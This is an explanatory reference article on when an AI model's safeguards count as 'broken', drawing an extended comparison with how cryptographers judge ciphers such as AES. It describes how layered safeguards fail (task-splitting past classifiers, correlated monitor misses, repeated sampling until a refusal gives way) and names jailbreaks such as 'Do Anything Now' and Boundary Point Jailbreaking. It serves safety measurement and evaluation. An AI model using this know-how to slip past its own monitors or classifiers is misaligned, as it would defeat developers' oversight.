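# When an AI model's safeguards count as broken, and what to measure attacks against

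## Safeguards, jailbreaks and why "broken" needs a definition

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The strongest models now write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of that help would be dangerous if misused, so developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Other people look for ways around these safeguards, and a way of prompting a model that gets past them is called a jailbreak.

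Journalists and researchers often write that somebody has "broken" a model's safeguards, but it is unclear what they mean. The existence of a jailbreak can't be enough, because it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune, as Anthropic conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and a word that applies to every model can't distinguish between them. Cryptographers call a cipher broken once some attack takes less work than trying every key. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a first draft of a common rating scale for jailbreaks in late 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

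### One request, several layers

Developers stack several safeguards, an approach they call defence in depth. The reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is that when one layer fails, the others can still prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. Anthropic lists access controls, classifiers, safety training and offline monitoring as safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The Frontier Model Forum covers the same kinds of measure in a report on safeguards and is fairly candid about where each one fails.

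Suppose someone asks such a model for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware is among the uses Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block every time.

A person first needs an account, and access limits govern who may use a model and in which version. A developer can check identities, release a new model to a few customers first, or keep a version with weaker safeguards for people it has vetted. Anthropic, for example, released the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. This layer fails when an attacker opens several accounts or gets in through an organisation that has wider access. There is no such layer when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone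 can then run a private copy.

A request from an ordinary account goes on to an input classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the text and scores how likely it is to ask for something forbidden. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the request. A Fable 5 user then sees a notice, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the classifier will block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic chose to err towards blocking. It gave Fable 5's cyber classifiers a wide "safety margin", so they also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic went further in biology and blocked almost all questions at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Harmful requests can still get through. For example, the Forum notes that some classifiers are weak against a task that an attacker has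 split into innocent-looking pieces.

If the classifier lets the request pass, the model itself may still refuse. Developers train for this by showing the model examples of refusals and by rewarding replies preferred by people or by other AI systems applying written principles. This training changes how the model tends to respond but not its underlying abilities, so a differently worded request can still draw out what it has learned about malicious software. The same request can also be refused on one try and answered on the next, because most services pick each piece of a reply partly at random.

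An output classifier then checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. This is hard to do well in cyber security because criminals do much the same work as penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems. According to Anthropic, the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authority, and a classifier can't determine either from the code alone.

Monitoring comes last. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks, and at some companies human reviewers check what the automatic systems flag. The developer can then close the account and retrain the faster classifiers, but it can't take back an answer that has already reached the user. Human review is slow, and keeping conversations for later review reduces users' privacy.

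For the ransomware to reach the user, the input classifier, the refusal training and the output classifier all have to miss the same request. If each missed one request in ten, independently of the others, one request in a thousand would get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But it is doubtful that the misses are independent. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests and found that 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than independent failures would predict. Combining all seven monitors did worse than using the best one alone. With false alarms held to 1% of harmless requests, the combination missed 184 of the 344 harmful requests that the model itself had failed to refuse, while the best single monitor missed 153. Karne tested openly available models and monitors, and a commercial developer's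 private safeguards may do better. Even so, multiplying the failure rates of separate layers is unreliable without checking how far their failures overlap.

Layers also make "broken" ambiguous. If someone gets a model to start writing ransomware but the output classifier cuts the reply off, they have beaten the refusal training and obtained nothing. Observers will disagree about whether that is a jailbreak or a sign that the system worked.

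### The vocabulary of an attack

A prompt is everything the model receives before it replies, such as the user's question, the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unlocking" might become "unlock" and "ing".

For jailbreaks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give a definition that makes the moving parts visible. Start with a harmful prompt $P$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to it and sends the result. The jailbreak succeeds if

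$$\mathrm{Judge}(M(T(P)),\, P) = \text{true},$$

that is, if the reply to the altered prompt fulfils the purpose of the original one. The comparison has to be with $P$, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. A familiar example, which Kumari, in *Explained*, describes, is "Do Anything Now", a prompt that attempts to get ChatGPT to ignore its safety rules.

The judge in this formula, which other researchers call a grader, is the person or model that applies the success test. The success test is the rule that decides whether a single attempt defeated the safeguard. For example, a grader could be a second language model that reads the original request and the reply, then marks whether the reply contains working code. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a system in order to test it) and found that researchers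 often took their criteria from an earlier dataset or classifier without stating them. The same study applied eight graders to identical outputs. Changing the grader or its cutoff changed the measured success of the attacks, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

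A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. One example is a criminal with no programming skill, a paid account and a few hundred dollars who wants working ransomware. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies, like any subscriber to a chat service. With white-box access, the attacker can also see and use the model's internals, like someone who has downloaded a model with published weights. This difference matters a lot because someone running a private copy doesn't have to install the classifiers.

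Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack passes the success test. Anthropic researchers reported in February 2025 that jailbreaks worked 86% of the time on a version of Claude without classifiers and 4.4% on a version with them, according to Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks*. Comparing such rates is informative within one experiment that uses the same attacks and grader, but often not across experiments. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that do not measure the same thing.

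### One vague answer in a thousand tries

Careful people can disagree widely about whether a model's safeguards are broken. In a hypothetical case, a tester sends a model the same disguised request for ransomware 1,000 times. The model refuses 999 times and answers once, with a few vague paragraphs on how ransomware works and no code.

Counting by attempts, the attack success rate is 0.1%. Counting by requests, it is 100%, because there was one request and the model eventually answered it. Neither count is a mistake. Karne, for example, drew eight replies to each request and counted the request as answered if any one of the eight complied, which is a reasonable rule if an attacker can press the button eight times. It does mean that the result depends on the number of tries. If the chance of an answer on each try is $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one answer in $k$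 tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand, that comes to about 0.8% for eight tries and about 63% for a thousand. A developer who tests eight times will most likely see no failures, while an attacker who scripts a thousand tries in an afternoon will more likely than not succeed at least once. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries, which some testers do state. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the testing firm Gray Swan reports how often a related technique, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, succeeds "within 15 attacks".

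The reply's vagueness also makes it hard to classify. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then merges the first two into "refused" and the last two into "complied". That is a sensible way to get a yes or no, but a grader could put a few vague paragraphs in either of the middle categories, and that choice decides whether the tester reports one success or none. Under the definition from Xu and colleagues, the reply probably doesn't count as a success, because without code it does not give the attacker ransomware.

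After a reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company added that in a very small fraction of cases, the model might give information that was not detailed enough to help an attacker. Readers who don't trust Anthropic's grading will want to read the replies that weren't blocked before concluding that the safeguards hold.

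### Four questions behind the disagreement

Two people can agree on everything that happened in the thousand tries and still disagree about whether the safeguards are broken. They may differ about what the developer promised, what the attacker obtained, what resources the attack took, and what to compare the attack with. The rest of this reference covers these questions in order.

Whether a safeguard has failed depends on what the developer claimed it would do. A single vague answer about how ransomware works refutes a claim that the model will never discuss the subject, but not a claim that it will only keep unskilled criminals from getting working code. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, and ideally against which attackers and on what assumptions. Without such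 a statement, critics and defenders can each choose the standard that suits them.

Even when it is clear what a safeguard promises, people may disagree about how much an attacker's result matters. Working code is a more serious result than a few loose paragraphs, and a method that produces the code on demand is more serious than getting it once by luck. Anthropic separates minor jailbreaks, which get a request through the safety margin or into ambiguous territory, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range. In June 2026, the month Anthropic suspended Fable 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) concluded that people had got round the bar on cyberattacks almost at once. At the end of that month, Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported so far to be minor. Both statements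 can be true, and such disputes are common. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that developers listen to outside testers but contest how severe their findings are. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that does such testing, so he has both direct experience of these disputes and a stake in them.

A thousand tries take little effort if a script can send them overnight, but much more if the developer closes the account after the tenth. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI used one fixed search method to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at a cost of roughly $58, while the same method had found none for Fable 5 after $14,200. A yes-or-no measure of robustness would put a model that broke at $15,000 in the same category as Grok 4.5, although most people choosing between the two would want to know how much each cost to break.

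If the vague paragraphs contain nothing that an encyclopaedia lacks, the attacker gains nothing from them. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In its example, one jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, and another finds it today, when every scanner does. The second jailbreak rates zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale, although the model did the same thing both times.

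## How cryptographers decide that a cipher is broken

By the time a cipher comes into wide use, cryptographers have agreed on what an attacker must achieve, how to count the attacker's work and which attack to compare it with. If they later disagree about whether the cipher is broken, they can usually settle the dispute with a calculation.

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, so that only someone who holds the key can unscramble it. The best-known modern example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001 to replace an older standard, DES. AES works on blocks of 128 bits, or 16 bytes. The version with a 128-bit key, AES-128, puts each block through ten rounds of mixing. The full specification is public, so the key is the only thing an attacker doesn't know.

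### Trying every key

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are $2^{128}$ possible keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Cryptographers call the set of possible keys the key space. A simple program could list its members in order.

In exhaustive key search, the brute-force attack on a cipher, the attacker tries the possible keys one by one. They need one block of an original message and its encrypted form, which is realistic because many files and messages begin in predictable ways. They encrypt the original block under each key and check whether the result matches the real encrypted block. A wrong key matches by accident with probability $2^{-128}$, so the attacker should expect about one false match over the whole key space. A second known block is enough to identify the right key, because the chance that any wrong key fits both blocks is only about $2^{-128}$.

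Suppose the attacker owns a billion machines that each test a billion keys a second, for a total of $10^{18}$ keys a second. Trying every 128-bit key would take $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ seconds, or about $10^{13}$ years, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average the attacker would find the right key halfway through, after nearly 400 times the age of the universe.

Trying every possible key requires no understanding of AES and always succeeds eventually. Every cipher with a short, fixed key therefore has a working attack, and an attacker could even guess the key on the first try. Calling a cipher broken because a working attack exists would be as useless as calling a model broken because a jailbreak exists. Cryptographers instead consider how much computation an attacker needs to succeed. For example, an attacker who can try $2^{100}$ keys finds a 128-bit AES key with probability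 $2^{-28}$, or about one in 270 million.

### A game with an exact winning condition

Cryptographers define a successful attack through a security game, a set of rules that fix what the attacker may do and what counts as winning. Finding the key would be too narrow a definition, because someone who could read half of every message without learning the key would also have defeated the cipher. Cryptographers deliberately make the game easy to win, so that a cipher that withstands it should also withstand more ambitious attacks.

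For a block cipher such as AES, the standard game goes as follows:

1. A referee picks a secret key at random and tosses a coin.
2. The attacker sends blocks of their own choosing to the referee, up to a limit of $q$ blocks.
3. If the coin came up heads, the referee returns each block encrypted with AES under the secret key. If it came up tails, the referee answers from a random permutation, a rule that shuffles all $2^{128}$ possible blocks at random.
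4. After computing for at most time $t$, the attacker guesses which of the two they were dealing with.

Blind guessing is right half the time, so the attacker has to do better than that. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, quote the usual measure, which Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway introduced. The "insecurity" of AES is the best advantage that any attacker $A$ can achieve within the limits:

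$$\mathrm{Adv}(q,t) = \max_{A}\,\bigl|\Pr[A \text{ guesses AES} \mid \text{AES}] - \Pr[A \text{ guesses AES} \mid \text{random}]\bigr|.$$

An attacker can win this game by recovering the key or by noticing any reliable pattern in the output. Either way, the referee only has to check the attacker's guess against the coin, and doesn't have to judge whether the result was serious enough.

Other kinds of cryptography have their own games with equally exact rules. For digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* specifies a game in which the attacker may ask for signatures on messages of their choice. The attacker wins by forging a valid signature on any new message, even a meaningless one. NIST mainly considers attackers who ask for no more than $2^{64}$ signatures, because the honest owner of the key has to do the signing and will presumably do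 much less work than an attacker would.

### The claim, and what refutes it

A cipher offers $b$ bits of security if no attack wins the game with high probability for less than about $2^b$ operations. For AES-128, the usual claim is 128 bits, meaning that nothing does appreciably better than exhaustive key search. Bellare and Rogaway suggested a more precise version, which Bernstein and Lange quote:

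$$\mathrm{Adv}(q,t) \le c_1 \cdot \frac{t/T_{\mathrm{AES}}}{2^{128}} + c_2 \cdot \frac{q}{2^{128}}.$$

Here $T_{\mathrm{AES}}$ is the time one AES encryption takes, so $t/T_{\mathrm{AES}}$ is the number of keys the attacker has time to try. The first fraction is the share of the key space that those keys cover. The second fraction allows for what an attacker might learn from seeing many encrypted blocks. Bernstein and Lange complain that nobody can refute such a claim until somebody sets the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, and they propose 3 for both.

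The same formula can also cover a weaker cipher. For DES, Bellare and Rogaway divide $q$ by $2^{40}$, because cryptographers already knew of linear cryptanalysis, a statistical attack that improves as the attacker collects more encrypted blocks. An attack that stays within a claim like this one shows nothing new about the cipher. Cryptographers call an attack a break when it succeeds with less work than exhaustive key search, contrary to what people had claimed for the cipher.

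### The attack that made AES four times cheaper to break

The Register (2011) used the word "broken" in a headline about AES, and outraged readers complained. The headline was correct in the cryptographic sense of the word, which covers any attack faster than brute force, as the outlet explained in an added note.

Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger presented the attack in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*. It recovers an AES-128 key with computation equivalent to about $2^{126.1}$ encryptions and, according to the paper, always succeeds. No earlier method had recovered the key of the full cipher faster than brute force. Trying all $2^{128}$ keys would take about 3.7 times as much computation. The paper's table of results lists a slightly higher figure, $2^{126.18}$, which reduces that factor to about 3.5.

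The attacker saves work by sharing calculations between related keys. They sort the keys into groups and arrange each group in a square grid with $2^d$ rows and $2^d$ columns. In the ideal case, some value partway through the cipher depends only on the key's row when calculated forwards from the original block, and only on the key's column when calculated backwards from the encrypted block. The attacker can then do one forward calculation for each row and one backward calculation for each column, and look for pairs whose values match. This tests $2^{2d}$ keys with roughly the work of $2^d$ encryptions.

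AES mixes the key in too thoroughly for this to work across all ten rounds. Bogdanov and colleagues worked around this with a structure called a biclique. It links a set of intermediate values to a set of encrypted blocks so that every key in the grid connects exactly one pair, and for AES-128 it covers three rounds. For the other seven, the attacker stores some full calculations and redoes only the parts that change from one key to the next. Those parts are large enough that most of the ideal saving disappears. The attacker still has to work through every group of keys, but with less computation per group.

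The attack by Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011) would reduce the work of finding an AES-128 key from $2^{128}$ trials to the equivalent of about $2^{126}$. At $10^{18}$ keys a second, the search would take about 3 trillion years instead of about 11 trillion. The attacker would also need someone who holds the key to decrypt $2^{88}$ blocks of the attacker's choice, or about $5 \times 10^{27}$ bytes. That is about 17 million times the $2^{64}$ blocks that NIST later allowed attackers when it asked for new public-key schemes. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that their results do not threaten the practical use of AES in any way.

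Exhaustive search has shortcuts too, because a well-designed program doesn't repeat every step of the cipher for every key. Bernstein and Lange note that the usual formula leaves these shortcuts out. Correcting for them might erase a fourfold saving, though it wouldn't erase a millionfold one. *Better than Brute-Force* (Bogdanov, Kavun and colleagues, 2012) therefore compares hardware for the biclique attack with hardware for an optimised brute-force search.

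### Academic and practical breaks

A break that refutes the designer's claim but leaves users safe is often called academic. A practical break is one that somebody could carry out against a real user. The security writer Bruce Schneier made this distinction in a 2020 essay, reprinted on Schneier on Security as *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*. He observed that algorithms academics regard as broken remain usable in the real world. Repeatedly breaking the mathematics is much harder than breaking into the computer that runs it, so attackers mostly bypass the encryption.

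A cipher can also be useless without being broken. If a cipher has a 40-bit key and the best attack is exhaustive search, an attacker has about a trillion keys to try. The billion machines from the earlier example would get through them in roughly a millionth of a second. The cipher is still intact by the definition, because it provides the 40 bits of security that its designer claimed. Whether a cipher is broken depends on what its designer claimed, so users also need to know how large that claim was to judge whether they are safe.

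Cryptographers have good reason to keep such a strict standard, even though it raises alarms about attacks that nobody can run. Attacks tend to improve, so a small saving today may be the start of a larger one. A strict standard also prevents arguments over whether a fourfold saving is too small to count. In practice, though, cryptographers don't treat every break as an emergency. AES-128 dropped to about 126 bits of security, and people went on using it. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, retold another researcher's joke that exaggerates how cryptographers react, in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025). In the joke, cryptographers who find 126 bits of security instead of 128 run for the hills and start again from scratch, while computer-security engineers often make do with about 20 bits, and the best defences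 for image classifiers have about one, meaning that they work half the time.

Besides judging whether a cipher is broken, cryptographers measure how many of its rounds an attack can get through and how much help the attacker needs. Before 2011, the best attacks on AES-128 with a single unknown key reached seven of the ten rounds, as they had a decade earlier, which suggested a stable safety margin. Researchers had already attacked the full versions of AES with 192-bit and 256-bit keys, but only by assuming that the attacker could see messages encrypted under several keys and choose how those keys were related. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this assumption as rarely practical and do not count these attacks as a threat to AES in use. Even in cryptography, how much a break matters depends on the threat model.

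### Borrowing a baseline from another cipher

Counting a cipher as broken when an attack is faster than trying every key makes sense for AES, because nobody expected any attack to beat key search by much. That standard doesn't suit public-key cryptography, in which one key is public and a related one is secret. In the RSA system, for example, an attacker can recover the secret key by factoring a large public number into two primes. Known factoring methods are vastly faster than trying every candidate prime, and RSA's designers always knew this, so by that standard RSA would have been broken on the day it appeared. Cryptographers instead make the number long enough that the best known factoring method would take an impractical amount of computation. They usually rate RSA with a 3,072-bit number at about 128 bits of security.

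NIST faced this problem on a larger scale when it asked for post-quantum schemes, public-key systems that should withstand quantum computers. The candidates rested on many different mathematical problems, and NIST expected large uncertainties about both future quantum algorithms and the cost of quantum machines. It therefore defined five broad categories instead of asking for an exact number of bits. In each category, breaking the scheme must take at least about as much computation as a reference task on a well-understood standard. Two of the reference tasks are to find a collision in a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same fingerprint, and finding one by generic search takes about $2^{128}$ tries for a 256-bit fingerprint.

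| Category | Reference task | NIST's estimate of the cost in classical logic gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key search on AES-128 | $2^{143}$ |
| 2 | Collision search on a 256-bit hash | $2^{146}$ |
| 3 | Key search on AES-192 | $2^{207}$ |
| 4 | Collision search on a 384-bit hash | $2^{210}$ |
| 5 | Key search on AES-256 | $2^{272}$ |

The estimates count gates, the elementary operations of a circuit. Testing one key takes about $2^{15}$ gates (roughly 33,000), so the estimate for trying all $2^{128}$ AES-128 keys is $2^{143}$ gates.

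A scheme can therefore get a rating even if it has no natural key search of its own. Its designers estimate the resources that the best attack on it would need, then find the most demanding reference task that the attack matches. The attack has to match the task on every measure of resources that NIST considers relevant to practice, so a scheme can't qualify on one favourable measure alone.

Quantum computers show why this condition matters. In theory, Grover's algorithm finds a 128-bit key in about $2^{64}$ steps, but the steps must run one after another, and splitting the work among many machines loses much of the advantage. NIST therefore limits the number of consecutive gates and estimates the number of gates in a quantum search for an AES-128 key as $2^{170}$ divided by that limit. The search takes $2^{130}$ gates if the limit is $2^{40}$, roughly the number of consecutive gates that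 the quantum computers envisioned at the time could run in a year, and $2^{106}$ if the limit is $2^{64}$. People who disagree about future hardware will get different totals, but they can still ask whether a new scheme is harder to attack than AES under the same assumptions.

The categories also allow a milder verdict than "broken". When somebody finds an attack that contradicts a scheme's claimed category, NIST will usually move that version of the scheme down a category, and it may encourage the designers to submit a stronger version. NIST considers removing the scheme altogether only if the attack was so unexpected, or the original estimate so wrong, that the whole design looks immature. It finalised the first three standards from this process on 13 August 2024, according to Encryption Consulting's *What are NIST PQC Security Categories?*

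### What if preparation is free?

All of these comparisons require an agreed way to count an attacker's work, and Bernstein and Lange argue that the usual way is wrong. The standard definition judges a cipher by the best possible attack that runs within a time limit. It counts the work of running an attack but not the work of finding it, so it includes attacks that exist mathematically but nobody could ever discover.

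An attacker with a table listing what AES does to one fixed block under each of the $2^{128}$ keys could look up a key instantly. The first version of the definition by Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway counted only running time, so it treated this as a fast attack. They later added the length of the attacker's program, including any stored tables. The total for this attack is then $2^{128}$, the same as for brute force.

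Bernstein and Lange show that cleverer tables get around this rule. They use Martin Hellman's method, which stores long chains of keys in compressed form. To build a chain, the attacker starts with some key, encrypts a fixed block under it, and uses the result, slightly altered, as the next key. After $2^{43}$ steps, the attacker stores only the first and last keys. A table of $2^{43}$ such chains covers about $2^{86}$ keys with only $2^{43}$ entries. An attacker who sees the fixed block encrypted under an unknown key can continue the chain from there until it reaches a stored last key, then recompute that chain from its first key to find the unknown one.

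One table covers only a tiny part of the key space, so the attacker needs about $2^{43}$ tables, each with a slightly different rule for altering the result. Using them all takes about $2^{86}$ operations, and the total is still far below $2^{128}$ when the length of the tables is included. Building the tables takes about $2^{128}$ operations, but the standard definition ignores that work, so read literally it gives AES-128 about 86 bits of security. Bernstein and Lange are criticizing the definition and the published claims that rely on it. They stress that users have nothing to worry about, because a real attacker has to build the tables first.

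The distortion varies between systems, so the standard definition can rank them in the wrong order. In the paper's asymptotic analysis, ignoring preparation divides the exponent of the best attack's running time by 1.5 for elliptic-curve systems, a common kind of public-key cryptography, but only by 1.16 for RSA. The standard definition also treats an attack that runs in $2^{60}$ steps but takes $2^{300}$ to find as a greater danger than one that runs in $2^{70}$ steps and takes no effort to find. Bernstein and Lange ask why anyone should worry more about the first attack than the second.

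One reply is to keep the definition and accept the lower numbers, such as 86 bits of security for AES-128, which would leave the existing proofs unchanged. But the main reason to trust AES is that many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nearly all of them counted preparation as part of the computation an attack needs. Few people have studied attacks that allow unlimited, uncounted preparation, so the experts' failure is little evidence that AES resists them.

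An attack's preparation matters even when the attacker can spread that work over many victims. Bernstein and Lange give the example of an attack on a widely used elliptic curve that takes $2^{170}$ operations to prepare and $2^{85}$ to run. Spread over $2^{40}$ victims, about a trillion, the preparation still takes $2^{130}$ operations per victim, far more than running the attack takes. Sharing helps more against AES, where preparation for a billion target keys would come to about $2^{98}$ operations per key. But ordinary search can also share its work, by checking each candidate against all the targets at once. The saving therefore comes from having many targets, and it doesn't justify ignoring preparation. NIST deals with this separately, by listing resistance to attacks on many keys as a desirable property. The argument that shared preparation hardly matters will come up again for jailbreaks,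 which take little effort to reuse.

Underestimating the work an attack takes can also weaken security, even though it leads users to choose longer keys, because users have limited resources. Bernstein and Lange describe a user of a signature system with two size settings who has just enough resources for the recommended values of both. If the estimate leaves out the attacker's preparation, one setting looks too small, so the user raises it and has to lower the other to compensate. By the paper's calculation, the user loses several bits of real security as a result.

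Bernstein and Lange wrote out these replies to rebut them, and a committed defender of the standard definition might make a stronger case. The objection is strongest for comparisons between systems, because adding a fixed margin can't correct an error that differs from one system to the next.

Bernstein and Lange recommend two repairs. One is to measure an attack by the area of the computer chip multiplied by the time it runs, so that memory counts as well as calculation. A table of $2^{43}$ entries that takes $2^{43}$ steps to use then measures $2^{86}$ and covers about $2^{86}$ keys, which is no better than brute force. The other is to count the work of finding the attack, by requiring that a small program be able to produce it with limited resources. Both would require researchers to restate many theorems, and Bernstein and Lange concede that no available response is completely satisfactory.

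### The premises behind the definition

The cryptographer's definition of "broken" depends on an agreed way to count work and on four other premises. Whether prompts to an AI model satisfy those premises is a separate question.

1. **The space is known and finite.** Everyone agrees that AES-128 has $2^{128}$ keys, so everyone can work out the price of brute force before any attack appears. Without an agreed count, a new attack has no number to beat.
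2. **Anyone can check success exactly.** Two known blocks are enough to confirm a key. If the check wrongly accepted even one key in a million, a full search would turn up more than $10^{32}$ false keys and the attacker would be little better off than before.
3. **The generic attack is open to everyone.** Exhaustive search takes no talent or inside knowledge, only computing power and a little known text. Its cost therefore doesn't depend on who happens to be attacking.
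4. **The designer claims that nothing does better.** An attack on AES that beats key search refutes something people had asserted. A factoring method that beats trying every prime refutes nothing, because nobody ever claimed that RSA would resist it.

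## What the defender claimed, and what output refutes it

The cryptographer's definition assumes that the designer has claimed something. That premise carries over to AI models more easily than the others because it doesn't require anyone to count the possible prompts. A developer can state what a safeguard will prevent, and against whom, and others can try to prove the statement wrong. On this approach, a safeguard is broken when somebody refutes a stated claim about it under a stated threat model. Suppose a developer claims that people with ordinary paid accounts and no programming skill can't get working ransomware from its model. An expert who extracts ransomware from a private copy of the model has not broken that safeguard, because the claim didn't cover experts or private copies.

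In this sense, a developer can make its safeguards very hard to break by claiming very little, just as a cipher with a 40-bit key can be unbroken but useless.

### One success against many failures

If a developer claims that its model never writes ransomware, one working program refutes the claim, however many earlier attempts failed. Failed attempts can't prove such a claim. They only limit how likely success is. Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent attempts, all chosen in the same way, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of seeing $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest success rate that the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence:

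$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 1,000 attacks all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a pool of more than 100 million possible combinations of known techniques. None was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, meaning a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. If the 1,000 attacks were a simple random sample, as many as 300,000 combinations in the pool could still be universal jailbreaks. The test also doesn't cover attacks outside the pool. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, although it considers these particularly effective against the most robust models.

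An attempt to break a defence can also fail because the attack is bad. Nicholas Carlini gave an example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers had published a defence at a leading computer-security conference, meant to stop attackers from fooling an image classifier with tiny changes to an image, such as changes that make it label a cat as "guacamole". The classifier labelled 92% of ordinary test images correctly. When Carlini ran the researchers' own attack on a sample of the images, accuracy rose to about 100%, although an attack should lower it.

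An attack of this kind calculates which small change to each pixel would increase the loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier is), then makes that change. Carlini changed one character in the evaluation code so that the attack moved the pixels in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The original attack's failure was therefore almost no evidence that the defence worked.

Carlini could refute the defence this quickly because everyone agreed on what it had to do. Each test image has a correct label, and researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel only slightly, for example by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Carlini told his audience that he could check a new image defence in two days, but that he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. An exact claim lets researchers tell whether they are making progress, but it doesn't make the defence easier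 to build. By his count, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the image problem, and the best accuracy under attack had stopped improving much.

### Four claims a developer could make

Language model developers rarely make claims this exact. A statement that a model has "strong safeguards" could mean at least four things, which require different evidence.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would not |
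|---|---|---|
| The model never gives harmful help | One harmful answer, however the user got it | A reply that is not a refusal but contains nothing harmful |
| No universal jailbreak is known | One demonstrated universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works on only a few requests |
| A jailbreak costs at least X | A jailbreak that somebody found for less than X | A jailbreak that cost more than X |
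| Misuse stays below an acceptable level | Good evidence that expected harm is above that level | A jailbreak that the developer fixes before much harm can follow |

A developer would be unwise to claim that its model never gives harmful help. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 plainly worded harmful requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old open model. They used no jailbreak and kept the default randomness setting of the program running the model. For half of the requests, at least one of the 100 replies was successful, according to a grader that scored how specific and convincing the replies were. A current commercial system with classifiers would probably do much better, but the experiment shows why a single refusal is poor evidence that a model will never comply.

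Whether a universal jailbreak is known depends partly on how hard people have looked. The claim that none is known is true of any model that nobody has tested, and it can become false without any change to the model. It also depends on how testers define "universal". FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to succeed on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one domain, so one whose best result in any domain is 70% would not refute the claim. Anthropic could not have made this claim about at least three of its models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a universal attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, against the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Between 92% and 100% of the harmful biology prompts got past the classifiers, depending on the model.

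A claim about the cost of an attack resembles cryptographers' claims, but the defender has to allow for luck. If random search finds a jailbreak at an average cost of $10,000, about one attacker in a hundred will find one within the first $100. One cheap success therefore refutes a claimed minimum cost, but not a claimed average. The defender also has to specify whose cost is meant. When FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreak, it reports a lower bound on what an attacker who follows its method would probably have to spend, and adds that the real figure could be unboundedly higher. An attacker with a better method might spend far less without contradicting FAR.AI.

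### Refuting a claim about risk

The claim that misuse stays below an acceptable level is the closest to what the public cares about, and also the hardest to test. A developer could defend it with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer. Its top claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than some threshold $T$ of expected large-scale harm. It covers novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

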